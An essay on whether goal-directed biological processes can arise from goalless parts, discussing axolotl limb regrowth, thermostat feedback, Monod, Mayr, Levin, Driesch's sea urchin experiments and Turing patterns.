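# Can goal-directed life arise from parts that have no goals?

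## What is being claimed, and the terms it needs

Embryos, organs and whole animals reliably reach particular end states, sometimes by a new route when something blocks the usual one. Biologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether these end states should be called goals, and about where goals could come from if the atoms and molecules that make up living things have none.

Limb regrowth in the axolotl, a Mexican salamander, is a good case to start from. When an axolotl loses a limb, a bud of unspecialised cells called the blastema forms on the stump. It grows, takes on the pattern of a limb, and becomes a complete but undersized arm or leg, which then catches up with the rest of the body. Wells, Kelley and colleagues (2021) measured this process in animals 10 cm long in *Neural control of growth and size in the axolotl limb regenerate*. The miniature limb had formed by about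 day 38. It lengthened by 0.04 cm a day for roughly four weeks and by 0.02 cm a day over the next nine. After about 140 days, neither its size nor its growth rate differed significantly from that of an uninjured limb. The limb kept growing after that, because axolotls grow all their lives, but it no longer outgrew the rest of the body.

A student who asks how the cells know when to stop may get either of two answers. One is that no part of the system knows anything, and the limb emerges as each cell follows local chemical rules. The other is that the cells are correcting an error. The body is missing a limb, and the cells reduce the shortfall and stop when none is left.

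These sound like rivals, but whether they are depends on how the chemistry works. Lyubaykina, Knapp and colleagues (2025), in *Static morphogen scaling enables proportional growth in a tissue growth model*, built a mathematical model of the blastema around two signalling molecules, SHH and FGF8, which cells produce at opposite sides of the bud. Each concentration falls off roughly exponentially with distance from its source, over a characteristic length λ = √(D/β), where D measures how readily the molecule diffuses and β how fast it breaks down. Tissue grows only where both concentrations exceed a threshold. Growth pushes the two sources apart, the region of overlap shrinks, and at some size no point in the tissue has enough of both molecules. Growth then stops, whatever the threshold. (With only one molecule in charge, a threshold set too low lets the tissue grow for ever.)

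No cell in this model carries any information about the finished limb, which favours the first answer. But size affects overlap, overlap drives growth, and growth changes size, in a feedback loop. If someone cut a strip out of the middle of the tissue while the sources were still active, the sources would sit closer together, so overlap and growth would resume. The team did not run this experiment, and the result is inferred from the model, but it suggests that "emergent chemistry" and "correcting an error" can both accurately describe the same process.

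The model covers only the first phase of growth, and much about the rest is unknown. Wells and colleagues found that the later growth depends on nerves. They argue against a fixed "set-point" of size because the right size keeps changing as the animal grows. Their argument rules out a target length, but it may not rule out a target ratio of limb to body. According to Cherubino and McCusker in *Limb Patterning*, no one yet knows how the cells regrow only the missing parts and not a whole second limb.

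### Goals without minds

A goal, in the minimal sense required here, is a state that a system tends to reach or keep despite disturbances. For a room thermostat, that state is a room at a chosen temperature, say 20 °C, called the set point. The thermostat measures the air temperature with a sensor, compares it with the set point, and switches a heater on or off to correct any difference.

Suppose it is 5 °C outside, and the heater running non-stop would keep the closed room 30 degrees warmer than the outside air. To hold the room at 20 °C, the heater has to run half the time. Someone then opens the window a little, and the room loses heat one and a half times as fast. The temperature drops, the sensor detects the change, and the heater stays on longer. The room settles back at about 20 °C, with the heater running three-quarters of the time. In the flat next door, an identical heater runs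 on a timer, half an hour on and half an hour off. With the window shut, that room also averages 20 °C, and a visitor could not tell the two systems apart. With the window open by the same amount, the room with the timer cools to 15 °C and stays there.

The first arrangement measures a deviation from a set point and acts to reduce it, which engineers call feedback control. Feedback control can fail, which is why the definition refers to a tendency. For example, if a wide-open window triples the heat loss, the room still drops to 15 °C even though the thermostat keeps the heater on constantly.

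The minimal definition of a goal does not require awareness, let alone conscious purpose, which means having an end in mind and acting for the sake of it. A thermostat has no conscious purpose. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University and a prominent critic of the usual view of goals in biology, draws a similar line in Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, where he reserves the word "purpose" for agents that can think about having goals. His definition of a goal is looser than the minimal one, though. For Levin, a system has a goal whenever goal-based tools let an engineer predict and control it well, so whether it has a goal depends partly on who is observing it.

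Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) did most to define purpose so that a machine can have it. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that their paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* defines a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object has a definite relation to another object or event. It reserves the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by the remaining error, the gap between the present state and the final one, as in a target-seeking torpedo. A clock is built for a purpose and its motion is orderly, but it isn't teleological because there is no final condition that it moves towards, and the same is true of the heater on a timer. A snake's strike at a frog is an intermediate case, because the snake aims the strike but moves too fast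 for any further signal from the frog to correct it.

Scientists had distrusted talk of goals mainly because it seemed to require a cause that comes later than its effect, as if a finished limb could guide the cells that build it. A thermostat needs no such cause, because its heating responds to the current gap between the room's temperature and the set temperature. Rosenblueth and colleagues could therefore say that teleology, in their restricted sense, is compatible with determinism.

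The minimal definition also covers a marble released on the side of a bowl, which comes to rest at the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a nudge. The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought the marble clearly had no goal, and added a condition to exclude it. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, judges that no such condition has worked, and doubts that thermoregulation, limb regrowth and salmon migration have anything deep in common beyond striking human observers as purposeful. Requiring feedback control would separate the marble from the thermostat, since nothing in the bowl measures a deviation. But it would also seem to exclude Okasha's example of a salmon heading for a home stream that has dried up, which still seems to have a goal though the stream can send it no signals.

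### Teleology and emergence

According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), the philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word "teleology" in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains the ends of things. The word now covers both explaining a process by what it is for and actually having a goal. "The heart beats in order to move blood around the body" is a teleological explanation, and we can accept it without believing that the heart has a goal.

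The biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the term "teleonomy" in 1958 so that biologists could describe goal-like behaviour without assuming a purpose behind it. The term attributes such behaviour to evolved mechanisms. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr included among his examples a salmon's return to the stream where it hatched. He held that an evolved program guides the fish and exists before the journey begins, so no later event has to cause an earlier one. Okasha thinks the genetic program is "at best a metaphor", because the activity of genes depends so much on their surroundings.

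What a behaviour aims at can also differ from what it is for. Some freshwater plankton keep the light around them roughly constant by moving up and down through the day. They correct for changes in light, but natural selection probably favoured the behaviour for a benefit that varies with light, such as safety from predators.

The student's first answer also relies on "emergence", so that term needs similar care. A pattern of the whole is weakly emergent if it follows in principle from the parts and their interactions. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) added the stricter condition that one can derive the pattern only by simulation, working through the parts' behaviour step by step. His examples come from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. One starting shape of five live cells, the R pentomino, spreads and throws off debris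 in all directions. The rule determines whether it will grow for ever, but the only known way to find out is to run it, which shows that the growth stops after 1,103 steps. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* records some philosophers' objection that a definition based on what one can derive describes the limits of knowledge and not a feature of the world. Bedau meant it to describe a feature of the world, and argued that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to simulate.

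A property of a whole is strongly emergent if nobody could derive it from the parts, even in principle. The usual candidate is consciousness, if it steers the brain's cells in a way that the cells' own powers cannot account for. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and observes that philosophers seeking scientific support for it kept citing the same few papers, by then some 25 years old.

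People who call a limb emergent nearly always mean that it is weakly emergent, which doesn't settle whether it has goals. The R pentomino is weakly emergent but doesn't correct errors, since removing one of its five starting cells leads to a quite different outcome. A thermostat corrects errors, but it isn't weakly emergent because anyone can work out what it will do without a simulation. Levin draws the same contrast between "open-loop emergence", in which simple rules produce a complex outcome, and processes that reach the same outcome by new means after a disturbance. He adds that simple emergent systems lack this ability. The two-gradient model of the limb bud makes his claim look too strong, at least for modest corrections, because the model's rules are simple and local but still form a closed loop.

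### Three claims in one picture

The standard picture in biology is that goals are absent at the lowest level of nature and appear later, through organisation and natural selection. It contains two claims, and a third often travels with them:

- **The bottom claim:** the lowest level has no goals.
- **The sufficiency claim:** parts without goals, suitably organised, are enough to produce goal-directed systems.
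- **The explanation claim:** a description in terms of parts without goals is always the best one to use.

These claims are logically separate, though people tend to accept or reject them together. If we treat the thermostat's components as the lowest level, the bottom claim and the sufficiency claim are both true, because the sensor, switch and heater have no goals by themselves but together hold a room at 20 °C. The explanation claim can still be false. Someone predicting what will happen when the window opens, or when the dial moves to 18 °C, does better with "it keeps the room at the set point" than with an account of currents in the switch. That description also applies to a thermostat made of entirely different parts.

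In their 1943 paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues described a patient with a damaged cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. When the patient tries to lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. A machine that overshoots its target and then overcorrects behaves in the same way, so they suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement. Describing the movement in terms of its goal led them to a hypothesis about its mechanism.

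The bottom claim can be true while the sufficiency claim is false. Vitalists, for example, held roughly that matter has no goals, and that organisms have them because something beyond ordinary matter directs the matter in them.

It is also possible, though stranger, for the bottom claim to be false and the other two true. Levin has suggested that even a bowling ball has "nano-goals", since a roller-coaster engineer has to get a car up the hill but can rely on it to roll down by itself. If he is right, the bottom claim is false. The sufficiency claim could still be true, because it is about what parts without goals would be enough to produce, whether or not any exist. But the thermostat would no longer be good evidence for that claim, since each of its screws would already have a tiny goal. A defender could reply that no screw has the goal of keeping a room at 20 °C, and that this is the goal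 that needs explaining. The explanation claim might be true too, if the ordinary equations of motion predicted everything the ball does and the talk of nano-goals added nothing.

The thermostat shows only that parts without goals can produce goal-directed behaviour once somebody has organised them. It doesn't explain how such parts came to be organised without an engineer. The standard explanation is natural selection.

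### An assumption or a result

These three claims may be axioms, rules of method, or results. An axiom is a statement that reasoning starts from and does not argue for. A rule of method is an assumption that researchers adopt to guide their work and judge by what it yields, without first proving it. A result is a statement that the evidence could have contradicted but did not.

*Molecular basis of positional memory in limb regeneration* (Otsuki, Plattner and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear example of a result. The team suspected that a gene called *Hand2* maintains the identity of cells on the rear side of an axolotl's limb. Skin from that side can set off an extra limb when grafted into a wound on the front side. Unmutated skin did so in three of six operations, and skin in which the team had mutated *Hand2* did so in none of six. The numbers are small, but the experiment could have produced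 evidence against the hypothesis.

Nobody has a result like that for the explanation claim. The claim covers every biological process and every rival description, so success with one gene or one limb cannot establish it. Such successes can support it as a rule of method, under which researchers look for the local mechanism first and see how far it goes. Monod's rule that science assumes no purpose in nature is similar.

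In a 2026 interview with Thought Economics, Levin describes a student who asks how limb cells know when to stop and is told that the question uses the wrong vocabulary. Levin says the reply assumes that the simplest kind of mechanism, with no goals or memory, can handle everything important in development. He calls this "an assumption, not a result". He grants that it was once sensible. When developmental biology began, the only options were to treat cells as dumb like rocks or as smart like "humans and angels", and treating them like rocks made for better science. In his view, the theory of feedback has given us machines with goals since the 1940s, so restricting explanations to mechanisms without goals is no longer justified.

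His words target the explanation claim. In the same answer he accepts that one can say of the very simplest mechanisms that "nothing knows anything", which is close to the bottom claim, though hard to reconcile with the bowling ball. On sufficiency, the laboratory insists on its own page that there is always "physics underneath". He also questions lower-level explanations in other interviews. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that biologists are wrong to assume that what matters lies in "going down in scale", and in 2024 he told Theories of Everything that one of biology's biggest myths concerns which level gives the best explanations. He sometimes goes further, as when he claims later in the Thought Economics interview that some abilities come from a source other than design, evolution or training, which would challenge sufficiency.

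Levin seems right that the explanation claim is an assumption. But he also calls it "factually incorrect", and to support that he needs cases in which thinking in terms of goals led to discoveries that the search for mechanisms had not. He accepts this standard in *nothing in biology makes sense without teleology*, where he concedes that one can always tell "an atomic story" after the event and asks that any framework be justified by new discoveries. Work on the axolotl limb does not clearly favour him by that standard so far, since the two-gradient model and the *Hand2* experiments both came from people looking for local mechanisms.

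Those people are also less strict about vocabulary than Levin's story suggests. He says students hear the same reply "uniformly", but Otsuki and colleagues write of "positional memory", and James Monaghan, a biologist who has studied axolotl regeneration for decades, told National Geographic that his team's work gives insight into "how a limb knows what to grow back".

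## Monod's rule that science assumes no purpose in nature

Jacques Monod, a French molecular biologist who shared the 1965 Nobel Prize in medicine, openly stated that science assumes no purpose in nature. He called this assumption the postulate of objectivity in *Chance and Necessity* (1970). In a 1971 New York Times interview, excerpted on Today in Science History, he described it as the postulate "that there is no plan, that there is no intention in the universe".

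The book defines the postulate more narrowly than the interview does, as a rule about what scientists count as knowledge rather than a claim about the universe. At the end of the first chapter ("Strange Objects" in the German edition, *Zufall und Notwendigkeit*), Monod writes that scientists refuse to accept that anyone can reach true knowledge by explaining a phenomenon through a final cause, or "project". He dates this refusal to Galileo and Descartes and their principle of inertia. In Aristotle's physics, a stone falls because it is heading for its natural place. Under the principle of inertia, a moving body has no destination and continues in a straight line until something acts on it.

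Monod adds that nobody will ever prove the postulate, because no one could devise an experiment showing that there is no goal anywhere in nature. He is right that it can't be proved, as with any claim that something exists nowhere, but evidence can still support or weaken such a claim. For example, no experiment can prove that perpetual-motion machines are impossible, but centuries of failed attempts to build one are strong evidence that they are. Whether failures to find goals can count as evidence in the same way depends on what a goal is. Anyone can test for a goal in the minimal sense by disturbing the system and watching whether it recovers, as when someone opens the window in the room with the thermostat. But no experiment can test for a goal that makes no difference to what happens.

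In the minimal sense, though, nature does contain goals, since a human body holds its temperature near 37 °C in summer and winter. Monod recognized that the same objectivity that keeps purposes out of science also requires biologists to admit that living things pursue them. He considered this apparent contradiction the central problem of biology.

Monod's example is one *E. coli* bacterium in a millilitre of water with mineral salts and a few milligrams of sugar. After 36 hours there are several billion bacteria, which have turned about 40 per cent of the sugar into cell parts and burned the rest to carbon dioxide and water. The total entropy, or disorder, has risen by slightly more than the minimum that the second law of thermodynamics requires, so the bacteria have broken no physical law. Yet the process runs in one direction, towards more cells, as if each bacterium had a project. Monod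 saw a deep contradiction in this, "at least apparently", and thought biologists had to either show that it was only apparent or prove that it had no solution.

Monod's "project" differs slightly from a goal in the minimal sense. He assigns every organism one overall project, to pass on the structure of its species, and says this choice is arbitrary. Anything that helps is part of the project, even love poems that win a shy man a partner.

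### A programme in place of a purpose

Pittendrigh and Mayr had worked on a way to reconcile the rejection of purpose in nature with the goal-directed behavior of organisms. According to Okasha, Pittendrigh coined the term "teleonomy" to save a valid form of teleology from being rejected along with the discredited ones. Darwinism gives biologists good reason to deny that evolution has a goal, but no reason to deny that the organisms it has produced seek mates, food and warmer places.

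Mayr added an account of where the direction comes from. In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), he separated the causes that act within an animal's lifetime from the evolutionary causes that shaped its species. A salmon, for example, swims upstream both because of hormones and smells and because its ancestors bred successfully by doing the same. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) recounts that by 1974 Mayr considered the problem of teleology entirely resolved. He defined a teleonomic process as one "which owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". Natural selection shapes the programme over many generations, and the developing organism carries it out. The process stops when it reaches its endpoint. In meiosis, the cell division that leads to eggs and sperm, the endpoint is a cell with a single set of chromosomes. Mayr called a programme "closed" if the genes fix every instruction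 and "open" if experience can modify it, and he thought that open programmes govern most complex animal behaviour.

On this account, a bacterium that seems to aim at becoming two bacteria is following instructions, and it has those instructions because they led its ancestors to multiply. Nothing has to intend the outcome, so the contradiction that troubled Monod is only apparent.

Mayr accepted that feedback often helps a process reach its endpoint despite disturbances, but he thought it merely improved precision and that the programme was what mattered. He therefore wanted to include clocks, which Rosenblueth and colleagues denied were teleological. By his definition, even a heater on a timer is arguably goal-directed, although it lets the room go cold.

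Nagel objected that the knee reflex follows a programme too, and hardly anyone would say it has a goal. He also argued that we can't see the programme, so we must be judging goal-directedness by something else. Okasha finds this second argument unconvincing, because how we recognise a goal-directed process and what makes it goal-directed are separate questions.

Nahas's more basic objection is that Mayr and Pittendrigh treat organisms as if they were artefacts. A knife has a purpose because somebody made it or uses it to cut. Nahas argues that a goal must belong to an agent, and natural selection is not an agent, so if it takes the maker's place, the purpose belongs to no one. This objection counts against anyone who hopes to get from programmes to the richer kind of purpose, where things can go well or badly for someone. It counts much less against goals in the minimal sense, which a thermostat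 has regardless of who installed it.

### How selection can produce a set point

Mayr's solution depends on natural selection doing what an engineer does for a thermostat. A hypothetical population of a million bacteria shows how it could. Every cell makes a certain amino acid, a building block of protein, at full speed whether it needs it or not. Then a DNA copying error in one cell changes the first enzyme in the production line, so that the finished amino acid sticks to the enzyme and switches it off. When the amino acid piles up, production stops, and when it runs low, production starts again. This keeps the cell's supply near a steady level and saves energy that the other cells waste.

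Suppose this saving gives the cell and its descendants, which inherit the altered enzyme, 1 per cent more offspring per generation than the other cells. If they don't die out early by chance, the ratio of new cells to old grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. The two types become equally common when 1.01ⁿ = 1,000,000, which happens after n ≈ 1,390 generations. At one generation an hour, that takes about two months.

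A copying error made one cell different, its descendants inherited the difference, and the difference affected how many offspring they had. Over many generations, selection gave the population a feedback loop and a set point that nobody chose, and no step required a goal. Enzymes of this kind exist, and Monod helped to explain how they work.

Manfred Eigen, a chemist who wrote the preface to Monod's German edition, explains why copying errors never stop. The molecules involved in copying must bind to each other strongly enough to withstand the jostling of heat, but if they bind too strongly, copying becomes too slow. Binding of intermediate strength lets some errors through. Monod lists the kinds: one pair of DNA letters may replace another, pairs may be lost or added, and longer stretches may be scrambled. Eigen also answers the old complaint that "survival of the fittest" only means "survival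 of the survivor" by arguing that survival is not the only measure of fitness. In the example, a chemist could measure the energy that the altered enzyme saves before anyone knew which cells would take over.

Selection can begin only when cells already copy themselves accurately enough to preserve a useful change, but with enough errors to produce one. Monod builds on this to argue that accurate reproduction, which he calls invariance, has to come before teleonomy. Vitalists reverse the order, and so do the thinkers he calls animists, who see a purpose at work in the whole cosmos. They hold that an original purpose came first, and that it preserves species and guides their evolution.

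But in living cells, copying depends on proteins, to which Monod assigns nearly all teleonomic work. Selection can improve the copying machinery once it exists, but it can't explain the first things that copied themselves. Crystals are a possible clue, because they reproduce a structure without any teleonomic equipment, although Monod notes that they are far simpler than any organism. He discusses the origin of life, and the "puzzling" origin of the genetic code, in a chapter on the limits of biological knowledge. Eigen is more confident and sees the passage from large molecules to the first cells as one step among many.

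Monod also argues that selection is the only theory proposed so far that is compatible with the postulate of objectivity. He admits that this doesn't prove the theory. The argument also risks being circular, because anyone who accepts selection for this reason can't then use it as evidence for the postulate. But there is independent evidence for selection. For example, microbiologists have watched bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics.

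### How well the evidence supports the assumption

Defenders of the assumption usually point first to its record. For three centuries, scientists have found physical and chemical explanations for processes that looked purposeful. Monod thought that the idea of objective knowledge had won recognition solely through its "prodigious powers of performance". This record is good evidence for the sufficiency claim, because the known parts and forces might have turned out not to account for what the organism does. It has little bearing on the bottom claim, because a biologist who has traced a process to its molecules doesn't normally test whether the molecules have goals.

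The record of mechanistic explanations is weaker evidence for the explanation claim than it looks, because a field that accepts only mechanisms as answers will accumulate them even if other kinds of explanation would also have worked. Biologists also often use goals in their explanations. Dieci (2025), in *The Most Inescapable Perspective*, quotes the textbook *Molecular Cell Biology*, in which insulin and glucagon "work together to maintain a stable blood glucose level". A student who learned only that insulin lowers blood glucose and glucagon raises it might miss that together they keep it stable.

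A different argument starts from physics. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, point out that modern physics and chemistry explain events without referring to goals. A physicist can work out where a cannonball will land from its position, its velocity and the forces on it, without knowing the intended target. This is the most direct support for the claim that the most basic parts of living things have no goals. It doesn't show that organisms have none, because hearts and thermostats are also absent from the laws of physics, yet both exist.

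A common argument for assuming no purpose in nature is that final causes belong to human nature and not to the universe. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Dieci quotes, objected that this assumes a basic difference between the two, and he thought that assumption came more from metaphysics than from science. He has a point, since human beings are part of the universe. But the argument from physics doesn't need that assumption, because it requires only that calculations give correct results without including goals.

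If they do, parsimony, the principle of assuming no more than necessary, favours leaving goals out at the lowest level. Nobody has to credit a bowling ball with "nano-goals" to predict that it will roll downhill. In the Thought Economics interview, Levin puts the burden of proof on those who believe in a sharp boundary. He takes a continuum as the default because every person starts as "a little blob of chemicals" and ends up talking about hopes and dreams. But a quantity can rise smoothly from zero, as the water in a filling bath does. So even if there is no sharp boundary between chemicals and people, it doesn't follow that chemicals have small goals.

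Parsimony can favour goals when applied to the explanation claim. Bourrat and Barron observe that an explanation in terms of goals can be shorter than a step-by-step one, take less computation, and suggest hypotheses about how something works. They also warn that it may leave out critical details. For example, "the thermostat keeps the room at 20 °C" is brief, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what happens when the window is wide open.

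Critics also complain that appeals to purpose are empty. Francis Bacon called the search for final causes in nature sterile four centuries ago. Before Darwin, as the evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala recounts, people either accepted without explanation that organisms suit their way of life or credited God, who had given man kidneys "to regulate the composition of his blood". This did not explain how a kidney filters blood. Levin agrees with the complaint as far as it goes. He says his only problem with "God did it" is that it has no research agenda, and he asks people who offer it what their next experiment will be.

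Monod makes a similar criticism of the philosopher Henri Bergson, who described life as a drive that struggles with inert matter and forces it to organise. Bergson refused to tie this drive to any particular end, so it is hard to see what observation could count against it. Such criticisms weaken the vitalist rivals of the sufficiency claim. They don't apply to goals in the minimal sense, because anyone who names a set point makes a prediction that could fail.

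Mayr, one of the main architects of the standard picture, rejected the explanation claim and defended statements about goals. Iain McGilchrist, in *ch 12 extract 7*, an online instalment of his book *The Matter with Things*, quotes Mayr's remark that translating such a statement into non-teleological terms invariably produces "a meaningless platitude". McGilchrist's example is a turtle that comes ashore in order to lay her eggs. Saying only that she comes ashore and lays her eggs reports the two events but drops the expectation that she will try another beach if something blocks this one.

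In *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, Nahas and Sachs report the philosopher Denis Walsh's view that mechanisms answer "how" questions, goals answer "why" questions, and each answer is complete without the other. They concede that theories that treat whole organisms as goal-directed agents remain marginal among scientists. Walsh may also separate the two kinds of answer too sharply. Rosenblueth and colleagues started with the goal of a patient's reaching movement, and this led them to a hypothesis about the mechanism in the cerebellum.

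### Rocks, angels and control theory

Levin's case against the assumption is partly historical. He says that leaving goals out was justified when the choice was between rocks and angels, but that control theory, the engineering theory of feedback, has since removed the need. In the Thought Economics interview, he describes a hierarchy of mechanisms. The lowest are too simple even for homeostasis, which means keeping an internal condition steady. Higher up are machines with goals, machines with goals at several scales, and machines that process information about themselves. He complains that developmental biologists, unlike neuroscientists, try to explain everything with the lowest level. In an essay quoted by Bourrat and Barron, Levin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett more bluntly "suggest biologists catch up" with engineers, who have long had a practical science of purposeful mechanisms.

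The history is more complicated than that, because Immanuel Kant had described another option in 1790. Nahas explains that Kant thought organisms organise themselves, so that each part is both a means and an end for the others, which is true of neither rocks nor angels. The biologists who shaped the standard picture also knew about control theory. Monod called one chapter of his book "Microscopic Cybernetics", and in 1959 he had written a long manuscript called *Enzymatic cybernetics*. Pittendrigh and Mayr both said that cybernetics had influenced their idea of teleonomy. Nahas argues that neither of them kept the most distinctive features of cybernetics, and Mayr's low opinion of feedback fits that argument. Levin's account therefore fits Mayr better than Monod, whose chapter deals with regulatory proteins and the logic of their control.

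A defender of the standard picture can also reply that engineers build thermostats and other control devices from parts without goals. Control theory therefore gives us no reason to think there are goals at the lowest level. It also provides some of the clearest evidence for the sufficiency claim, since we can take such a device apart and find only those parts.

This reply is a good defence of the bottom claim and the sufficiency claim, but Levin mainly disputes the explanation claim. The reply supports him there, because the thermostat is easiest to predict from its set point even though its parts have no goals.

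The reply also assumes that the parts have no goals, which is easier to accept for a switch than for a cell. The student in Levin's story asked about the cells of a limb, and cells regulate their own acidity and metabolism. Levin attributes small goals of this kind to single cells, and a much larger one to the group of cells that rebuilds the limb. A biologist can believe that molecules have no goals and still accept that cells do. So the example of a thermostat's components is not enough to support "nothing here knows anything." Bourrat and Barron cite DiFrisco and Gawne among those who still defend the traditional caution about attributing goals.

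### Axiom, rule of method or result

The word "axiom" best fits the claim that there are no goals at the lowest level of nature. Biologists take this claim from physics and reason from it, but their experiments don't test it. Monod's point about proof applies fully here, because no experiment could rule out every possible goal at that level, especially one that has no effects. Physics and parsimony still make the claim a sensible starting point, but physicists would have good reason to drop it if they found that they couldn't predict how particles behave without mentioning goals.

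The sufficiency claim is an established result for thermostats and single feedback loops in cells. For whole organisms, it is an extrapolation from many results, and the origin of the first copying systems remains unexplained. Evidence that a cell reliably did something its molecules and their interactions could not account for would count against the claim, but biologists have not yet established such a case.

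The thermostat example is enough to refute the explanation claim. It is still reasonable to give the more modest advice that researchers should look for the local mechanism first and not stop inquiring once someone has named a goal. This is a rule of method, and it may work better for some problems than for others.

Monod's postulate, as his book defines it, is also a rule of method, though he wouldn't have called it that. He called adopting it "an ethical choice" because nobody could have true knowledge before choosing a standard for it. But people can try a standard, see what it yields and then decide whether to keep it. By his own account, the postulate commands recognition only because of its results, and modern societies follow it in practice without having accepted it in their hearts. He also held that no one can suspend it, even provisionally or in a limited field, without leaving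 science. If the postulate rules out only final causes, Rosenblueth and colleagues complied with it, since their goals act through present error signals. If it rules out every explanation that mentions a goal, it would exclude their hypothesis about the cerebellum and much of Mayr's biology.

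## Driesch's divided sea urchin embryos

Hans Driesch, a German embryologist, believed he had found a counterexample to the sufficiency claim. In 1891 he separated the first two cells of sea urchin embryos, and single cells grew into whole larvae.

Driesch had expected half-larvae. Three years earlier, Wilhelm Roux had killed one of the first two cells of a frog embryo with a hot needle, and the surviving cell had developed into half an embryo. Roux and the biologist August Weismann thought that cell division splits up a complicated structure in the egg's nucleus, so that each cell ends up with instructions for only one part of the body. On this theory an embryo is a mosaic, and a cell that loses its neighbours can still make only its own part.

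Driesch wanted to confirm the theory in a second animal. According to Kearl's *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development*, Driesch put about a hundred two-celled embryos in a small glass container with a little seawater and shook them hard for about five minutes. Only about ten cells separated in each batch. If he shook too early, the embryos came out misshapen, and if he shook too late, the cells had already begun to divide again. After several rounds he had about fifty separated cells, and thirty of them survived the next few divisions.

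At first these cells behaved as Roux would have predicted. A normal sea urchin embryo of 16 cells has eight medium cells, four large ones and four small ones, and each of Driesch's halves had exactly half of each kind. By the first evening a half was an open bowl of about 200 cells. Then its rim began to bend inwards, and by the next morning it was a small closed ball. Driesch still expected the embryo to prove incomplete later, perhaps by forming a gut with only one side. A day later it had a complete gut, and it grew into a larva that was normal in everything but size.

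Driesch then rearranged the cells instead of removing them. He pressed embryos between glass plates so that the first eight cells lay in a single layer rather than two rings of four. After he released them, the next division added a second layer. According to Oxford University Press's *Further Development 2.2*, some nuclei that would normally have ended up in the future gut were now in the future outer layer of the body. The mosaic theory predicts a jumbled larva, but the larvae were normal.

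The frogs were less of an exception than they seemed. Roux had left the dead cell attached to the living one. When the American biologist T. H. Morgan repeated the needle experiment in 1895, the surviving cell made half an embryo if he left it alone, but it could make a whole one if he turned it over, which let its contents rearrange. Kearl adds that Jesse McClendon reproduced Driesch's result in frogs in 1910.

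### From a divided embryo to entelechy

These results disproved the mosaic theory as a general account of development. Driesch eventually went much further, concluding that no physical mechanism could explain them.

Driesch's argument concerns groups of cells in which any cell can form any part, but the cells together always form one well-proportioned whole. He wrote the fate of a cell in such a group as f(s, l, E), where s is the size of the piece of tissue and l is the position of its edges. Cutting away tissue changes both, so a cell that was in the middle of the embryo may end up near an edge and form a different organ. E is whatever stays the same in every case and keeps the proportions normal. Driesch tried to identify E by elimination.

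Driesch ruled out signals from outside the tissue because he could find none that marked different places for different organs. He also considered a substance that seeps in from both cut ends of a fragment and thins out towards the middle. He argued that two such signals acting independently would produce normal-sized structures at each end and nothing in between, whereas real fragments produce a complete set of smaller structures.

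Next Driesch ruled out the breakdown of a chemical compound into different products as an explanation of form. He granted that it could work in a very simple case: if the compound always split into three products in fixed proportions, and the products then separated, half as much compound would give three regions of half the size. But the bones of a foot are all made of the same material and have different shapes, so he thought differences in substance could not explain differences in form.

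The last candidate was a machine, which he defined broadly as any arrangement of physical and chemical parts that produces a particular effect. His case against it runs as follows:

1. A machine that builds a body with a definite structure in three dimensions must itself have a definite structure in three dimensions.
2. Any large enough piece of the tissue can build the whole body, so every such piece must contain the whole machine.
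3. These pieces overlap and differ in size. The same cell lies at the edge of one piece and in the middle of another, so it would have to be a different part of the machine in each.
4. No machine is like that, because a machine does not remain whole when someone divides it or shuffles its parts.
5. So there is no machine, and E is not an arrangement of matter at all.

Driesch called E "entelechy", a word he borrowed from Aristotle for something that carries its end within itself. He thought it was a basic element of nature that directed the cells towards the complete animal. That makes it an irreducible goal, because nothing about the parts explains why they develop towards that end.

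Driesch argued by elimination, but his list of candidate explanations was too short because he assumed that only a structured machine can build a structured body. That is true of a printing press, but a bowl of reacting chemicals can start out uniform and develop a pattern as the reactions proceed. If half is poured away, the rest is still the same mixture. Driesch thought it absurd that a machine could be "the same in all its parts", but a mixture is like that, and so is a tissue in which every cell carries the same genes.

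### A pattern from a uniform mixture

The British mathematician Alan Turing showed in 1952 how such a pattern can arise, and Alfred Gierer and Hans Meinhardt developed related models twenty years later. The best-known version has two kinds of molecule, an activator and an inhibitor. The activator stimulates production of both, while the inhibitor suppresses the activator and spreads faster.

A row of identical cells starts with both molecules spread evenly along it. By chance, one cell gets slightly more activator than its neighbours. The activator there makes more of itself, so a peak begins to grow. The peak also produces inhibitor, but much of it drifts away before it can stop the peak, and it prevents other peaks from forming close by. Further away, there is too little inhibitor to stop a second peak from growing. The row ends up with evenly spaced peaks, although no cell began with any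 information about where they should be.

The pattern's wavelength, the distance from one peak to the next, is proportional to √(D/k) if both molecules' rates change together. Here D is how readily the molecules spread and k is how fast they react. The range of the signals in the limb-bud model has the same form. The formula doesn't include the length of the tissue, so by itself it doesn't explain how Driesch's smaller larvae kept normal proportions.

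Suppose the wavelength is 100 micrometres and the embryo is 500 micrometres long, so there is room for five stripes, each of which becomes a different part of the body. An embryo half as long has room for two and a half, so it will form either two stripes, stretched to 125 micrometres each, or three, squeezed to about 83. In both cases the animal lacks parts. To fit all five stripes into 250 micrometres, the wavelength would have to fall to 50. That would require reactions four times as fast, or molecules that spread a quarter as readily, because the wavelength varies with the square root of the diffusion rate divided by the reaction rate.

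A pattern with a fixed wavelength is good enough for some tissues. Brückner and Tkačik (2026), in *Marr's Three Levels for Embryonic Development*, mention hair follicles as an example of Turing patterning, and a smaller patch of skin can manage with fewer hairs. Such a pattern can even repair itself, because if one peak is destroyed, the inhibitor around it fades and the activator can build up again. But this restores the spacing between peaks, and a larva needs a fixed set of parts.

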